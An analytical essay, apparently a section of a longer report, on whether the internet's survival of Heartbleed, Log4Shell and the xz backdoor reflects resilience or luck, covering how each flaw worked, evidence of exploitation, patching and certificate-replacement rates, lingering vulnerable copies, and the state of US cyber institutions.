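# Whether surviving Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor shows resilience or luck

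## What happened with Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor?

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor are security failures in free software that much of the internet runs on. They became public in April 2014, December 2021 and March 2024. Each could have given attackers a way into a very large number of machines at once, but nobody has shown that any of them led to the disaster people feared at the time. Some specialists take this as evidence that the world finds and repairs such flaws before they cause the worst damage, while others think the world got lucky.

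All three were in shared components, which are pieces of software, or nowadays AI models, that many separate systems build on, so that one flaw affects them all. Programmers rarely write everything themselves. If code to compress a file or encrypt a connection already exists, they reuse it, usually as a "library". The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024) that everything people use contains dozens of these libraries. Some are commercial and some are open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse the code. Reusing libraries saves an enormous amount of work, but the people who run a system often do not know what is inside it. When the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, looked into Log4Shell, it found no list of who used the affected component, or even of the products that contained it (*Review of the December 2021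 Log4j Event*, 2022).

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were latent flaws, which are accidental security mistakes in released software that are not yet publicly known. The xz backdoor was an implant, a hidden function that someone put into a component on purpose. ("Backdoor" is the usual word for an implant that gives access or control.) Aeva Black, who led the open source security section at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made the same distinction in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), a set of interviews with five specialists. The difference matters to people searching for vulnerabilities because nobody is trying to keep a latent flaw hidden, and the programmers who made the mistake will normally be glad to fix it. Whoever is behind an implant may work for years to keep reviewers and testing tools away from it and may build it so that nobody else can use it, both of which happened with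 xz.

Catastrophe here means harm across many organisations at once that ordinary patching and recovery cannot undo within months. In January 2003 a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer scanned over 90 percent of the internet in less than ten minutes. Jason Healey, then on the security team of an investment bank, recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week while it patched, and that he later counted millions of dollars in costs. The bank recovered, so its experience does not meet the definition. Healey also writes that Heartbleed and Log4Shell "drove waves of intrusions", but both could still fall short of catastrophe.

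### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections. Popular web servers such as Apache and Nginx use it, as do many mail, database and messaging programs. Version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, added a small feature called the heartbeat extension, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. Ordinary web traffic hardly needed it. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that the protocol underneath such traffic already does this check, and that the extension was designed for a less common kind of connection.

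A heartbeat request contains a one-byte type, a two-byte number giving the length of the payload, the payload itself, and some random padding. The receiver sends the payload back. The affected versions of OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. If a request carried five bytes but gave a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes, the server copied the five bytes and whatever lay next to them in memory, and returned up to 64 KB to the sender. That memory could hold passwords, other people's decrypted traffic or the server's private key. A malicious server could also read a visitor's memory in the same way. The fix was a single check that discards any request whose stated length exceeds its payload.

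Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April a security firm, Codenomicon, found the same bug independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. Once the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the bug, they decided to release the fix, and published version 1.0.1g with a security advisory on 7 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook had known beforehand, but Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper found out when the public did.

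The hidden time of a flaw is the time between its first release and its discovery by someone who reports it. For Heartbleed, that was 737 days. The definition counts only reported discoveries because nobody can date a discovery by someone who kept quiet.

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because they first scanned those sites about two days after the disclosure, when many operators had already patched. The upper figure includes every site that supported heartbeats and ran server software known to be affected. The lower one includes only those whose support for newer encryption standards suggested that they ran OpenSSL 1.0.1 or later. Codenomicon's guess at the time, 66 percent, was the market share of Apache and Nginx. At least 44 of the hundred most popular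 sites were vulnerable.

### Log4Shell

Log4j records events in programs written in Java, such as logins, visitors' requests and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages.

In July 2013 a community member requested a new Log4j feature and supplied the code. The feature used JNDI, a standard way for a Java program to fetch data or objects by name, including from a server elsewhere on the network. If a log message contained a specially marked reference, Log4j now looked it up instead of treating it as plain text. That could mean contacting whatever server the reference named, trusted or not, and loading what came back.

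An attacker therefore needed only to get a line of text into the log, and programs routinely log input from strangers, such as failed usernames and search terms. The text pointed to a server the attacker controlled, and the victim's machine ran the code that server supplied. Unlike Heartbleed, which leaked memory, this flaw let the attacker take control of the machine. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave it a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, because an attack was simple and required no account or user action.

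The Log4j team reviewed the feature through its normal process and accepted it on 18 July 2013. The Cyber Safety Review Board credited the foundation with clear roles for vetting, testing and approving new code. On 24 November 2021 an engineer on Alibaba's cloud security team emailed the foundation a description of the flaw, a pointer to the vulnerable code and a working demonstration.

The volunteers then prepared the fix in public, as open source projects generally do. They committed it on 5 December and marked a candidate version for release the next day. Three days later, the Alibaba engineer wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, where a security company had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of an attack. The board thought it a reasonable guess that someone had worked out the flaw from the candidate version, but could not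 confirm this. Apache brought the official release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, a day after the flaw became public.

The flaw went unreported for eight years and four months after the team accepted the code. It had been in released software for slightly less time, because the release came later. The board wrote that hundreds of millions of devices were potentially affected.

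### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools. Its library, liblzma, is used in places users never see, including the package installers of the main Linux families. For years, Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils alone as an unpaid hobby.

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the takeover in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, then followed it with more useful ones. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Tan's patches were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A "Dennis Ens" joined in that May. Collin answered in June that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens wrote that he was sorry to hear it and asked why Collin did not pass the project on. Many of the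 email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. By the end of December 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan built an official release for the first time.

The preparation took most of another year. Tan became xz's contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for errors in important open source projects by feeding them odd inputs, a technique called fuzzing. In June 2023 another newcomer, "Hans Jansen", supplied a change that lets the library choose between versions of a function while a program starts up. This can be an innocent way to gain speed, but the backdoor later relied on it, and in July Tan got OSS-Fuzz to stop testing the feature. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, note that an automated check labelled Tan's request as ready to merge because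 Tan was by then a recognised contact for xz. The trust Tan had gained in one project thus carried over to another. They also found that in November 2021 Tan's account had replaced a safer function with a less safe one in a different compression project. It is unclear whether that change was connected to the plot.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the backdoor in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) and explained that it had two parts. Most of the code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test data. Compression libraries are tested on damaged and unusual files, which look like noise to a human reader and which reviewers seldom study. The other part was an altered build script, which was included only in the release archives that Linux distributions download to build their own packages, so someone reading the repository would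 not have seen it. When a distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and linked it into liblzma. It did so only under particular conditions, which Freund suspected were partly meant to make the backdoor harder to investigate.

The backdoor targeted the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to Linux machines remotely. The standard SSH server does not use liblzma, a hobbyist's compression library. But Debian and several other distributions modify the server to report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on those systems. The modified server loads a library called libsystemd, which depended on liblzma, so liblzma's code ran inside the SSH server.

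Once loaded, the implant redirected a function that the server calls when it checks a key at login. Freund had not worked out exactly what the hidden code checked for, but because it ran before login was complete, he expected it to allow unauthorised access or remote code execution. Lins and colleagues, drawing on later analyses, describe it as running commands only for whoever held one particular private key.

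Tan added the test files on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The implant soon set off errors in a memory-checking tool, so Tan repaired it, gave a false explanation for the change and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. The systemd developers, who were trimming dependencies, had merged a change that removed liblzma from libsystemd. Cox judges that this would have defeated the attack. Tan and Jansen pressed Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu to take the new release. Freund, who had been investigating SSH logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, warned Debian and other distributors privately on 28 March and the public on 29 March.

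By the time the xz backdoor was discovered, the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux, including Debian's testing branch and the Fedora 40 beta. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* (2024), an article on the Linux news site LWN, reports that they had also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which ships new software continuously. The backdoor had gone undetected for 33 days, after a campaign of about 29 months.

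| | Heartbleed | Log4Shell | xz backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | OpenSSL (encryption) | Log4j (logging) | XZ Utils (compression) |
| Kind of flaw | Latent flaw; leaks memory | Latent flaw; runs an attacker's code | Implant; runs commands for one key holder |
| Hidden time | 737 days | About 8 years 4 months, from acceptance of the code | 33 days |
| Finder | Neel Mehta, Google; then Codenomicon | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud | Andres Freund, Microsoft |
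| Reach | 24–55% of popular encrypted sites | Hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices | Mostly pre-release Linux versions; far wider if it had stayed hidden |
| Source | Durumeric and colleagues | Cyber Safety Review Board | Cox; Freund |

### Two readings of the same events

Schneier attributes survival to luck and cites xz as evidence. He argues that the internet's security depends on countless obscure libraries maintained by unpaid and sometimes vulnerable volunteers. An attacker wore down one of those volunteers, and distributions were about to take the backdoored release as a routine update. The attack failed because a man noticed that a program was doing a strange amount of work, which Schneier calls the sort of thing people easily overlook and even more easily ignore. He writes that we got "extraordinarily lucky". He adds that nobody can say how many other maintainers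 are exposed to the same pressure, and he finds it impossible to believe that the xz operation was the only one of its kind.

He may slightly overstate how quickly the backdoor would have spread. He estimates that it would have been in both Debian and Red Hat within a few weeks, but Christopher Robinson of Intel, another specialist DFRLab interviewed, expected community versions of Linux to adopt it first and enterprise versions only later. The argument doesn't depend on this timing, only on the claim that no one else was about to look.

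The two older cases support it in a different way. Anyone who found the flaw first could have used it secretly, for two years with Heartbleed and eight with Log4Shell, and the public record would look much the same up to the day of disclosure. Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, also in the DFRLab interviews, was uneasy about how often a single analyst prevents a disaster. He compared it to a football team that relies on outstanding individual performances to win, either because the opponent is very evenly matched or because the stars are covering for structural weaknesses. He conceded that the pattern might be selection bias, since lone heroes make good stories.

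Black takes the other side. Asked whether xz was an example of the open source model working, Black said it was, because the open code let an unaffiliated outsider detect the compromise and let others remove it before wide deployment. CISA had seen no break-ins resulting from it. Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, argued that if xz had been proprietary, Freund could never have investigated it and the backdoor would have spread. Fiona Krakenbürger, co-founder of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, found it telling that an attacker had invested so much time and effort and still failed. A co-founder of Tidelift, a company in the open source business, made much the same case in *Is xz actually an open source success story*. All of them also want more money and support for maintainers.

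A reader commenting on the LWN article argued more generally that an implant reverses the usual security saying that attackers have to be lucky only once while defenders have to be lucky every time. The implant has to go unnoticed by everyone, on every machine, every day, and one curious person is enough to expose it. On this view it hardly matters that the finder happened to be Freund, because thousands of people have the skill, tools and access to chase down an odd symptom. This is a good argument about implants that cause symptoms, as this one did. It is weaker for one that runs cleanly, and nobody caught the xz code by reading it.

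Some writers on AI reason from the same kind of record. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will often favour defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker arrives. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that society responded to the internet worms by paying people to report bugs, hardening browsers and operating systems, automating testing and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting computers. Fuzzers and similar tools later made it possible to find flaws at a scale no human can match, and they became mainly tools of defence even though anyone could download them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models should call for extraordinary measures if society has absorbed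 all that.

Their evidence comes from worms and bug-finding tools rather than these three incidents, and they attach large caveats: the transitions were painful, attackers had the advantage for a while, and schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They treat resilience as something governments have to pay for and have so far largely neglected. Healey finds the history of the same worms much less reassuring. He cites an estimate that they cost over $250 billion in today's money between 1999 and 2004, and he expects AI to bring similar years before the defences catch up.

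The LWN article supports both sides, attributing the discovery of the xz backdoor to a massive bit of luck and to a community with the skills and habits to make use of it. That seems right about xz, but it doesn't settle the two sides' main disagreement, which is about how long the backdoor would have lasted if Freund had put up with slow logins.

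## How much harm followed, and how complete were the repairs?

Several findings support the case for resilience. All of the hundred most popular websites had installed the Heartbleed fix within two days of the flaw's disclosure. Durumeric and colleagues searched old traffic recordings from four networks and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw before the public learned of it. The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals, examined classified government information, and reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. CISA had seen no break-ins through the xz backdoor.

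All of this is accurate, but an absence of reported harm can mean either that nothing happened or that nobody noticed. How reassuring it is depends on how likely people were to discover the harm. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that attackers secretly used a flaw before its disclosure. If people would have found evidence of nine in ten such attacks, finding none should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. If they would have found evidence of only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47 percent.

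Nobody could have overlooked a catastrophe that harmed many organisations for months, so the lack of any report is close to proof that none happened. Quiet theft of passwords, keys or documents is much harder to rule out, and most of the figures below relate to that kind of theft.

### Use of Heartbleed before its disclosure

A commenter on *More on Heartbleed* (2014), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, pointed out that a Heartbleed attack leaves no traces unless the operator keeps a copy of everything its servers send, which hardly anyone does. Durumeric and colleagues found networks that did have full recordings, then extended a traffic-analysis program to recognise heartbeat messages and flag suspicious ones.

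| Network | Full recordings from before the disclosure |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | February–March 2012; February–March 2013; from 23 January 2014 |
| National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center | From February 2014 |
| International Computer Science Institute | From the start of April 2014 |
| A decoy server on Amazon's cloud | From November 2013 |

The vulnerable version of OpenSSL was available for about 750 days before the disclosure. Going by these dates, the four networks' recordings together cover at most 235 of those days, less than a third. None of the networks was recording from April 2012 to January 2013, or from April to October 2013. From November 2013 until late January 2014, the only recordings came from one decoy server.

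Durumeric and colleagues call the result strong evidence that nobody who knew of Heartbleed was scanning widely for vulnerable servers in those periods, but add that such scanning could have taken place at other times. Their method also detects wide scanning much better than targeted use. An attacker who wants the contents of five particular mail servers has no reason to contact a laboratory in Berkeley, which a scan of the whole internet will eventually reach.

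In the week Heartbleed was disclosed, however, the technology site Ars Technica reported on two logs that seemed to contain attacks from months earlier. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, examined them and concluded that the first might be a false positive, because a security firm's scanning software could have produced the same pattern and one of the source addresses belonged to that firm.

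The second log, which Terrence Koeman had stored on magnetic tape in a vault, was more troubling. It recorded traffic from November 2013, including a heartbeat message with contradictory length fields. The message's bytes matched those of the demonstration attack that circulated after the disclosure. The two addresses that sent it appeared to belong to a larger group of machines that had been trying to record most of the conversations on Freenode and other chat networks. EFF thought this activity made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals.

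One man's log is weak evidence, and EFF wanted other operators to search their own records before anyone drew a firm conclusion. However, the clean result from the four networks does little to contradict it. The decoy server was recording that same month, but someone interested in chat networks would have had no reason to probe it.

On 11 April 2014, Bloomberg reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known of the flaw for at least two years and regularly used it to gather intelligence. The vulnerable version had then been out for two years and four weeks. If the sources were right, the NSA must have found the flaw within about four weeks of its release, or earlier in the development code, which had contained the heartbeat feature since the end of 2011.

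The US government flatly denied this and said that the NSA had not known of the flaw until a private-sector report made it public. Schneier, who was used to evasive official statements, called this one "word-game free". He also asked whether somebody should investigate the agency for incompetence if it had missed something so obvious. In the same statement, the government said it leans towards disclosing such flaws unless there is a clear national security or law enforcement need, so even by its own account it might have kept this one secret. An anonymous claim and an official denial don't settle whether the NSA knew, and the traffic recordings don't either, because they would rarely capture an intelligence agency's attacks on chosen targets.

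### Thefts after the disclosure

Durumeric and colleagues saw the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed about 21 and a half hours after the flaw was announced, from an address at the University of Latvia. By the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 addresses at the three networks they were still watching. About two thirds of the attempts came from one popular service that scanned servers for the flaw, so the total makes the attacks sound worse than they were. Excluding a decoy, seven sources succeeded, against 12 machines. However, the researchers warned that attackers had probably targeted popular sites before the large, indiscriminate scans began.

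The clearest victim was the Canada Revenue Agency. Its commissioner, Andrew Treusch, said that someone had used Heartbleed to remove about 900 social insurance numbers over six hours, according to the news report *Canadians' tax data stolen in Heartbleed breach* (2014). Help Net Security's *Confirmed Heartbleed victim* reports that the agency took its online services down on 8 April, the day after the disclosure, and restored them on 14 April. The theft therefore most likely happened between the disclosure and the shutdown. Durumeric and colleagues also mention 12 customers of the Bitcoin exchange BTCJam who together lost about $6,500 and got it back.

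A far larger theft may have started the same way. Between April and June 2014, attackers took the records of about 4.5 million patients from Community Health Systems, an American hospital group. David Kennedy, chief executive of the security consultancy TrustedSec, wrote that they had used Heartbleed to read login details from the memory of a Juniper device, used those details to log in to the company's private network, and then moved further in. In his post, Kennedy relied on one anonymous source close to the investigation, but Finkle and Kurane (2014) reported in the Reuters article *Hospital breach biggest yet to exploit Heartbleed bug* that he had referred to multiple sources.

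The company's filing did not explain how the attackers got in. *Examining the CHS Breach and Heartbleed Exploitation*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, treated a link to Heartbleed as possible and asked for more facts. The link is plausible, since Juniper had no advance warning of the flaw. Harm from Heartbleed could go unrecorded in cases like this, because an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password looks like the employee, and a company that later discovers the theft may never learn, or never announce, where the password came from.

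Even if Kennedy is right, the theft of 4.5 million patient records from one company is a serious crime rather than a catastrophe in the sense used here. Durumeric and colleagues still call Heartbleed a "security disaster", partly because of the cost of the cleanup.

### How far the Heartbleed repairs went

The speed of patching is the optimists' best evidence. The vulnerable share of popular encrypted sites fell from between 24 and 55 percent at Heartbleed's disclosure to 11 percent two days later. That means between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites had installed the fix or switched off the feature. By 4 June the share was 3.1 percent, so roughly nine in ten had done so within two months. These figures slightly overstate the progress, because the scanner sometimes timed out and recorded a vulnerable server as safe. The researchers put this error at between 6.5 and 10.5 percent,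 which is too small to change the conclusion that most vulnerable sites acted quickly.

Patching slowed after about two weeks, though, and progress across the internet depended largely on a small number of companies. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained over half of all vulnerable servers. From 22 to 23 April, the vulnerable share of encrypted servers on the public internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 percent, mainly because a few of those companies patched their machines.

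Many other owners probably couldn't patch because no fix was available for their devices. The researchers identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, storage devices, security cameras and a point-of-sale system for pizzerias. In a scan of the whole internet on 24 April, devices of this sort made up 56 percent of the machines still vulnerable.

Patching also did nothing about secrets that had already leaked. An encrypted site proves its identity with a certificate tied to a private key. Anyone who had copied the key could impersonate the site even after it installed the fix. A careful operator therefore had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it and revoke the old certificate, which tells browsers to stop trusting it.

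Few of the slower operators completed every repair. Of the popular sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, 73 percent patched within a month of the first scan, but only 10 percent replaced their certificates. Of those, 14 percent reused the old private key and so gained nothing by replacing them. Out of every thousand such sites, about 87 got a certificate with a new key, and only about 19 revoked the old certificate.

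These figures cover only sites that had not patched in the first two days, so they should not be applied to the whole web. More diligent operators had probably patched and replaced their certificates by then. Among all popular encrypted sites, 23 percent replaced certificates between 9 and 30 April, though only 4 percent revoked them. All but seven of the vulnerable sites in the top hundred had new certificates within a couple of weeks.

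It is unclear whether Heartbleed leaked many keys. The network company Cloudflare tested its own servers, failed to extract a key, and suggested that it might be impossible. Schneier reported this on 11 April and added a day later that somebody had extracted one. Extracting a key was therefore possible but hard, at least on the servers people had tried.

Durumeric and colleagues compared the response to Heartbleed with the response to a 2008 flaw in the Linux distribution Debian that had made keys guessable. Operators patched Heartbleed faster than the Debian flaw but replaced their certificates more slowly. The researchers suspect this was because every key affected in 2008 was known to be unsafe, whereas a key exposed to Heartbleed in 2014 was unsafe only if someone had stolen it. If so, many operators assumed their keys were safe because they had no evidence of theft.

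An attacker with a stolen key could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier, even after the site patched the bug, unless the site had used forward secrecy, a technique that prevents this. In May 2014 only 44 percent of the connections the researchers observed used it, and the share barely changed over the following months.

The companies that issue certificates processed about as many revocations in the three months after Heartbleed's disclosure as in the previous three years. Browsers learn of revocations from published lists, and Cloudflare estimated that distributing the much longer list would cost about $400,000 a month in bandwidth.

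The most encouraging finding is that emailing network operators about their vulnerable servers led more of them to patch. Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers looked up email contacts for the networks where vulnerable servers remained, left out embedded devices, and split the contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Just before the second mailing, 39.5 percent of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8 percent of the second, which makes the first group's rate 47 percent higher.

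The researchers counted a contact as patching if at least one machine on its list was fixed, so the result shows only how many had started. A couple of weeks after the second mailing, patching in both groups had levelled off at around 57 percent. Seventeen operators also answered a survey, and all of them had already known about Heartbleed and done something about it. Their main explanations were that they didn't control the remaining servers or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is small, but it fits the rest of the data. By late April, the obstacle was usually that operators didn't know or didn't control what was running on their own networks, rather than that they hadn't heard of Heartbleed. This problem mattered even more with Log4Shell.

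### Log4Shell's harm and its cost

The Cyber Safety Review Board had better access to evidence than any academic team. A technology company told the board about the earliest known use of Log4Shell, which took place over two days from 1 December 2021. The company thought this was consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The board also examined classified information, but found no other confirmed use by criminals or by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia before the disclosure on 9 December.

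This is stronger evidence than anything available for Heartbleed. Victims could also search their old logs for the attacker's text. But the flaw was in released software for about eight years, and few organisations can have kept complete logs for that long. The evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about late 2021 but much less so about earlier years such as 2016.

Attacks came quickly after the disclosure. One technology company saw scanning jump within two hours. Five days in, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second, and Israel's cyber directorate counted about 3 million attempts in all. Observers often could not tell attackers from researchers checking who was vulnerable. The content-delivery company Akamai judged that about 57 percent of the activity in the first week came from known malicious actors, while a security company attributed much of the early volume to security vendors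 and researchers.

Some of the attacks worked. The board's report includes several ransomware cases between January and March 2022, a wave of attacks on servers running VMware's Horizon software from 19 January, hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, and what the security firm Mandiant called significant intrusion activity by several groups. Check Point, another security firm, saw state-backed attackers using the flaw. CISA listed Log4Shell among the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities of 2021, although it had been public for only the last three weeks of that year.

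When the board said that it had not learned of any "significant" attacks, it meant that nobody had reported a power grid, a hospital system or a government shut down through Log4j. Organisations were still harmed, as the board's own list of ransomware cases shows.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was surprised to find that Log4j had been exploited less than many experts predicted, but it treated this finding as tentative. No authoritative source on exploitation existed for any region or industry, though security vendors had anecdotes. Many organisations didn't record whether an intruder had come in through Log4j, and most of those that did had no duty to report it. The board had 90 days for the review and acknowledged that it had not reached every sector. It said it might have missed medical devices and home networking equipment, among others, and that organisations outside the United States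 might have had a different experience.

This should weaken the optimists' case only somewhat. Many quiet intrusions could have gone unreported under these conditions, but not a collapse of services across many organisations, which is the kind of harm experts had feared in December 2021.

The work of responding was a large part of the harm. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours protecting its own networks, about as much as 16 people work in a year. This is a single self-reported figure, and nobody knows how typical it was, so it can't support a reliable estimate for thousands of organisations. But many organisations told the board that the work took weeks or months and delayed other tasks, including the repair of other flaws. The board also worried that exhausted staff would leave the profession. Counts of attacks don't include this harm, although the work helped to prevent attacks.

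### Log4j copies that nobody has replaced

Installing the fix was harder than it had been for Heartbleed. Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, and by the end of December 2021 Apache had issued three further upgrades, two of which closed other ways for an attacker to run code. Organisations that had patched on 10 December had to update again. Often organisations couldn't find the component because it was hidden inside products they had bought. Security specialists had been promoting the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, for this situation. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, and none reported using them to locate Log4j.

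The board therefore called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. More than four years after the December 2021 disclosure, that forecast looks about right.

The best running figures come from Sonatype, which operates Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, and also sells tools for managing them. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported that 43 percent of Log4j downloads one month after the disclosure were of critically vulnerable versions. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* put the share in 2025 at about 13 percent, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, though Sonatype gives 42 million elsewhere. The share was 29 percent in India, 28 in China and 22 in Japan, but 9 in the United States and 8 in France and Brazil.

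Much of the fall from 43 to 13 percent in the vulnerable share of Log4j downloads comes from growth in safe downloads. People downloaded Log4j a little over 10 million times in the first month and about 25 million times a month in 2025. Vulnerable downloads therefore fell from over 4 million a month to about 3.3 million, assuming that Sonatype counted the same way both times.

Downloads are also not the same as installations, as Sonatype says in its notes on method. An automated system that rebuilds a program every night can fetch the same vulnerable file hundreds of times a year without exposing anything to the internet. A forgotten server set up in 2019 downloads nothing, so it is never counted. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how habitually programmers download vulnerable versions, but a poor measure of how many systems are exposed. Sonatype attributes the habit mostly to version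 numbers that nobody revisits and to other libraries that bring in Log4j without the programmer choosing it.

Another vendor, Contrast Security, monitors programs while they run, so its figure is closer to what organisations actually use. ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports that in late 2024 Contrast found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12 percent of Java applications. Applications without protection faced on average more than two successful attempts a month. Contrast's customers are not a random sample of software users, and a security company has a reason to publish alarming numbers. Still, two vendors with quite different methods arrived at 12 and 13 percent, which makes it hard to believe that the problem has gone away.

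Attackers have had more than four years to exploit Log4Shell, a public flaw of the highest severity, in an appreciable share of the world's Java software. Some attacks have succeeded, but no disaster on the scale feared in 2021 has come to light. That may be because the remaining vulnerable copies are mostly in unimportant or well-protected places. This would suggest resilience, since it would mean people fixed what mattered and left the rest, but nobody has the data to confirm this explanation.

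### The xz backdoor after its removal

Unlike Heartbleed and Log4Shell, the xz backdoor was usable only by the holder of one private key, who had 33 days to act and mostly pre-release systems to attack. An attacker who had put more than two years into the project had good reason to wait until the backdoor reached the stable versions of Linux that companies run. In this case, the lack of reported break-ins probably means there were few or none.

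The cleanup was less complete than the quick withdrawal suggested. Programmers often distribute software as "images", packages that contain a program together with the parts of an operating system it needs. Docker Hub is the largest public collection of them. In August 2025, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported 12 Debian images there that still contained the backdoor, nearly 17 months after Freund's warning. Other people had built their own images on top of these, which brought the total to more than 35. For four of the derived images, the newest available version contained the backdoor.

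The true number is certainly higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, and Binarly searched only a short list it had compiled by hand and through Google. It left out the other affected distributions and did not check images built on the derived images.

The danger from these images is small, as Binarly concedes, because the key holder could exploit one only if it were running an SSH server and reachable over a network. Binarly asked Debian to take the images down anyway. Debian refused, saying that they were outdated and nobody should be using them, and kept them as "historical artifacts", as TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports. Debian's position is defensible, but it assumes that people don't build on old images, and Binarly had just found two dozen cases where they had.

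### What became of the institutions of repair

If the world survived these incidents through resilience, the people and organizations that made the repairs should be well prepared for the next one. After Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues complained that OpenSSL received "negligible" support even though most secure websites depended on it, and they called for better ways to fund such projects. They also thought a code review would probably have uncovered the flaw.

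Eight years later, the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote almost the same thing about Log4j. It concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for one. It also found that in 2022 the volunteer community still lacked the means to write code to recognised security standards and have experts audit it. Only the second finding can count as a failure to learn from Heartbleed, because the 2013 lapse came before it. Sonatype says Log4Shell set off a wave of investment in open source security, but doesn't give a sum. Whatever money followed Heartbleed, xz still depended on one unpaid maintainer in 2021.

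In December 2021 CISA published a list of products affected by Log4Shell, to which outside researchers could contribute, and opened shared channels with companies. On 17 December it gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw. Companies in its new joint defence group gave it 17 threat analyses that it would otherwise have seen only days later. The people the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed generally valued these efforts. The board also heard anecdotally that the Federal Trade Commission had prompted a good deal of patching by threatening to take careless companies to court.

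The Review Board was part of this effort. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to examine major incidents much as investigators examine plane crashes. Log4j was its first case, and its members hoped to lay the foundations for many more. It was the only US body that had tried to establish, with access to classified material, how much harm such a flaw had done. President Trump disbanded the board after returning to office in January 2025, while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into phone and broadband networks, according to *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter.

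CISA has shrunk too. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 of its workers have left and that three senior House Democrats have introduced a bill that would make the agency assess whether it still has the people it needs. Staff numbers alone don't show whether the teams that handled Log4j are still there, which is presumably one reason the Democrats want the assessment.

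An executive order of 2 June 2026 instructs the Treasury, together with the NSA and CISA, to set up a voluntary industry clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). If it works, it would address a problem from December 2021, when defenders had to piece together advice from social media, vendors and several agencies. But participation is voluntary, and the Review Board couldn't say how often attackers had used Log4Shell because most reporting was voluntary too.

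CISA's role in the new arrangements is uncertain. The order gives it several tasks, but the White House left it out of a separate AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. When Log4Shell was disclosed in 2021, those companies knew whom to contact.

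## Was each flaw found by chance?

A discovery was lucky if the flaw would probably have stayed hidden much longer without the person who found it. That depends on who else was looking and how soon they would have found it. Heartbleed provides some direct evidence, because a second team found the flaw 12 days after the first.

### Two discoveries of Heartbleed in 12 days

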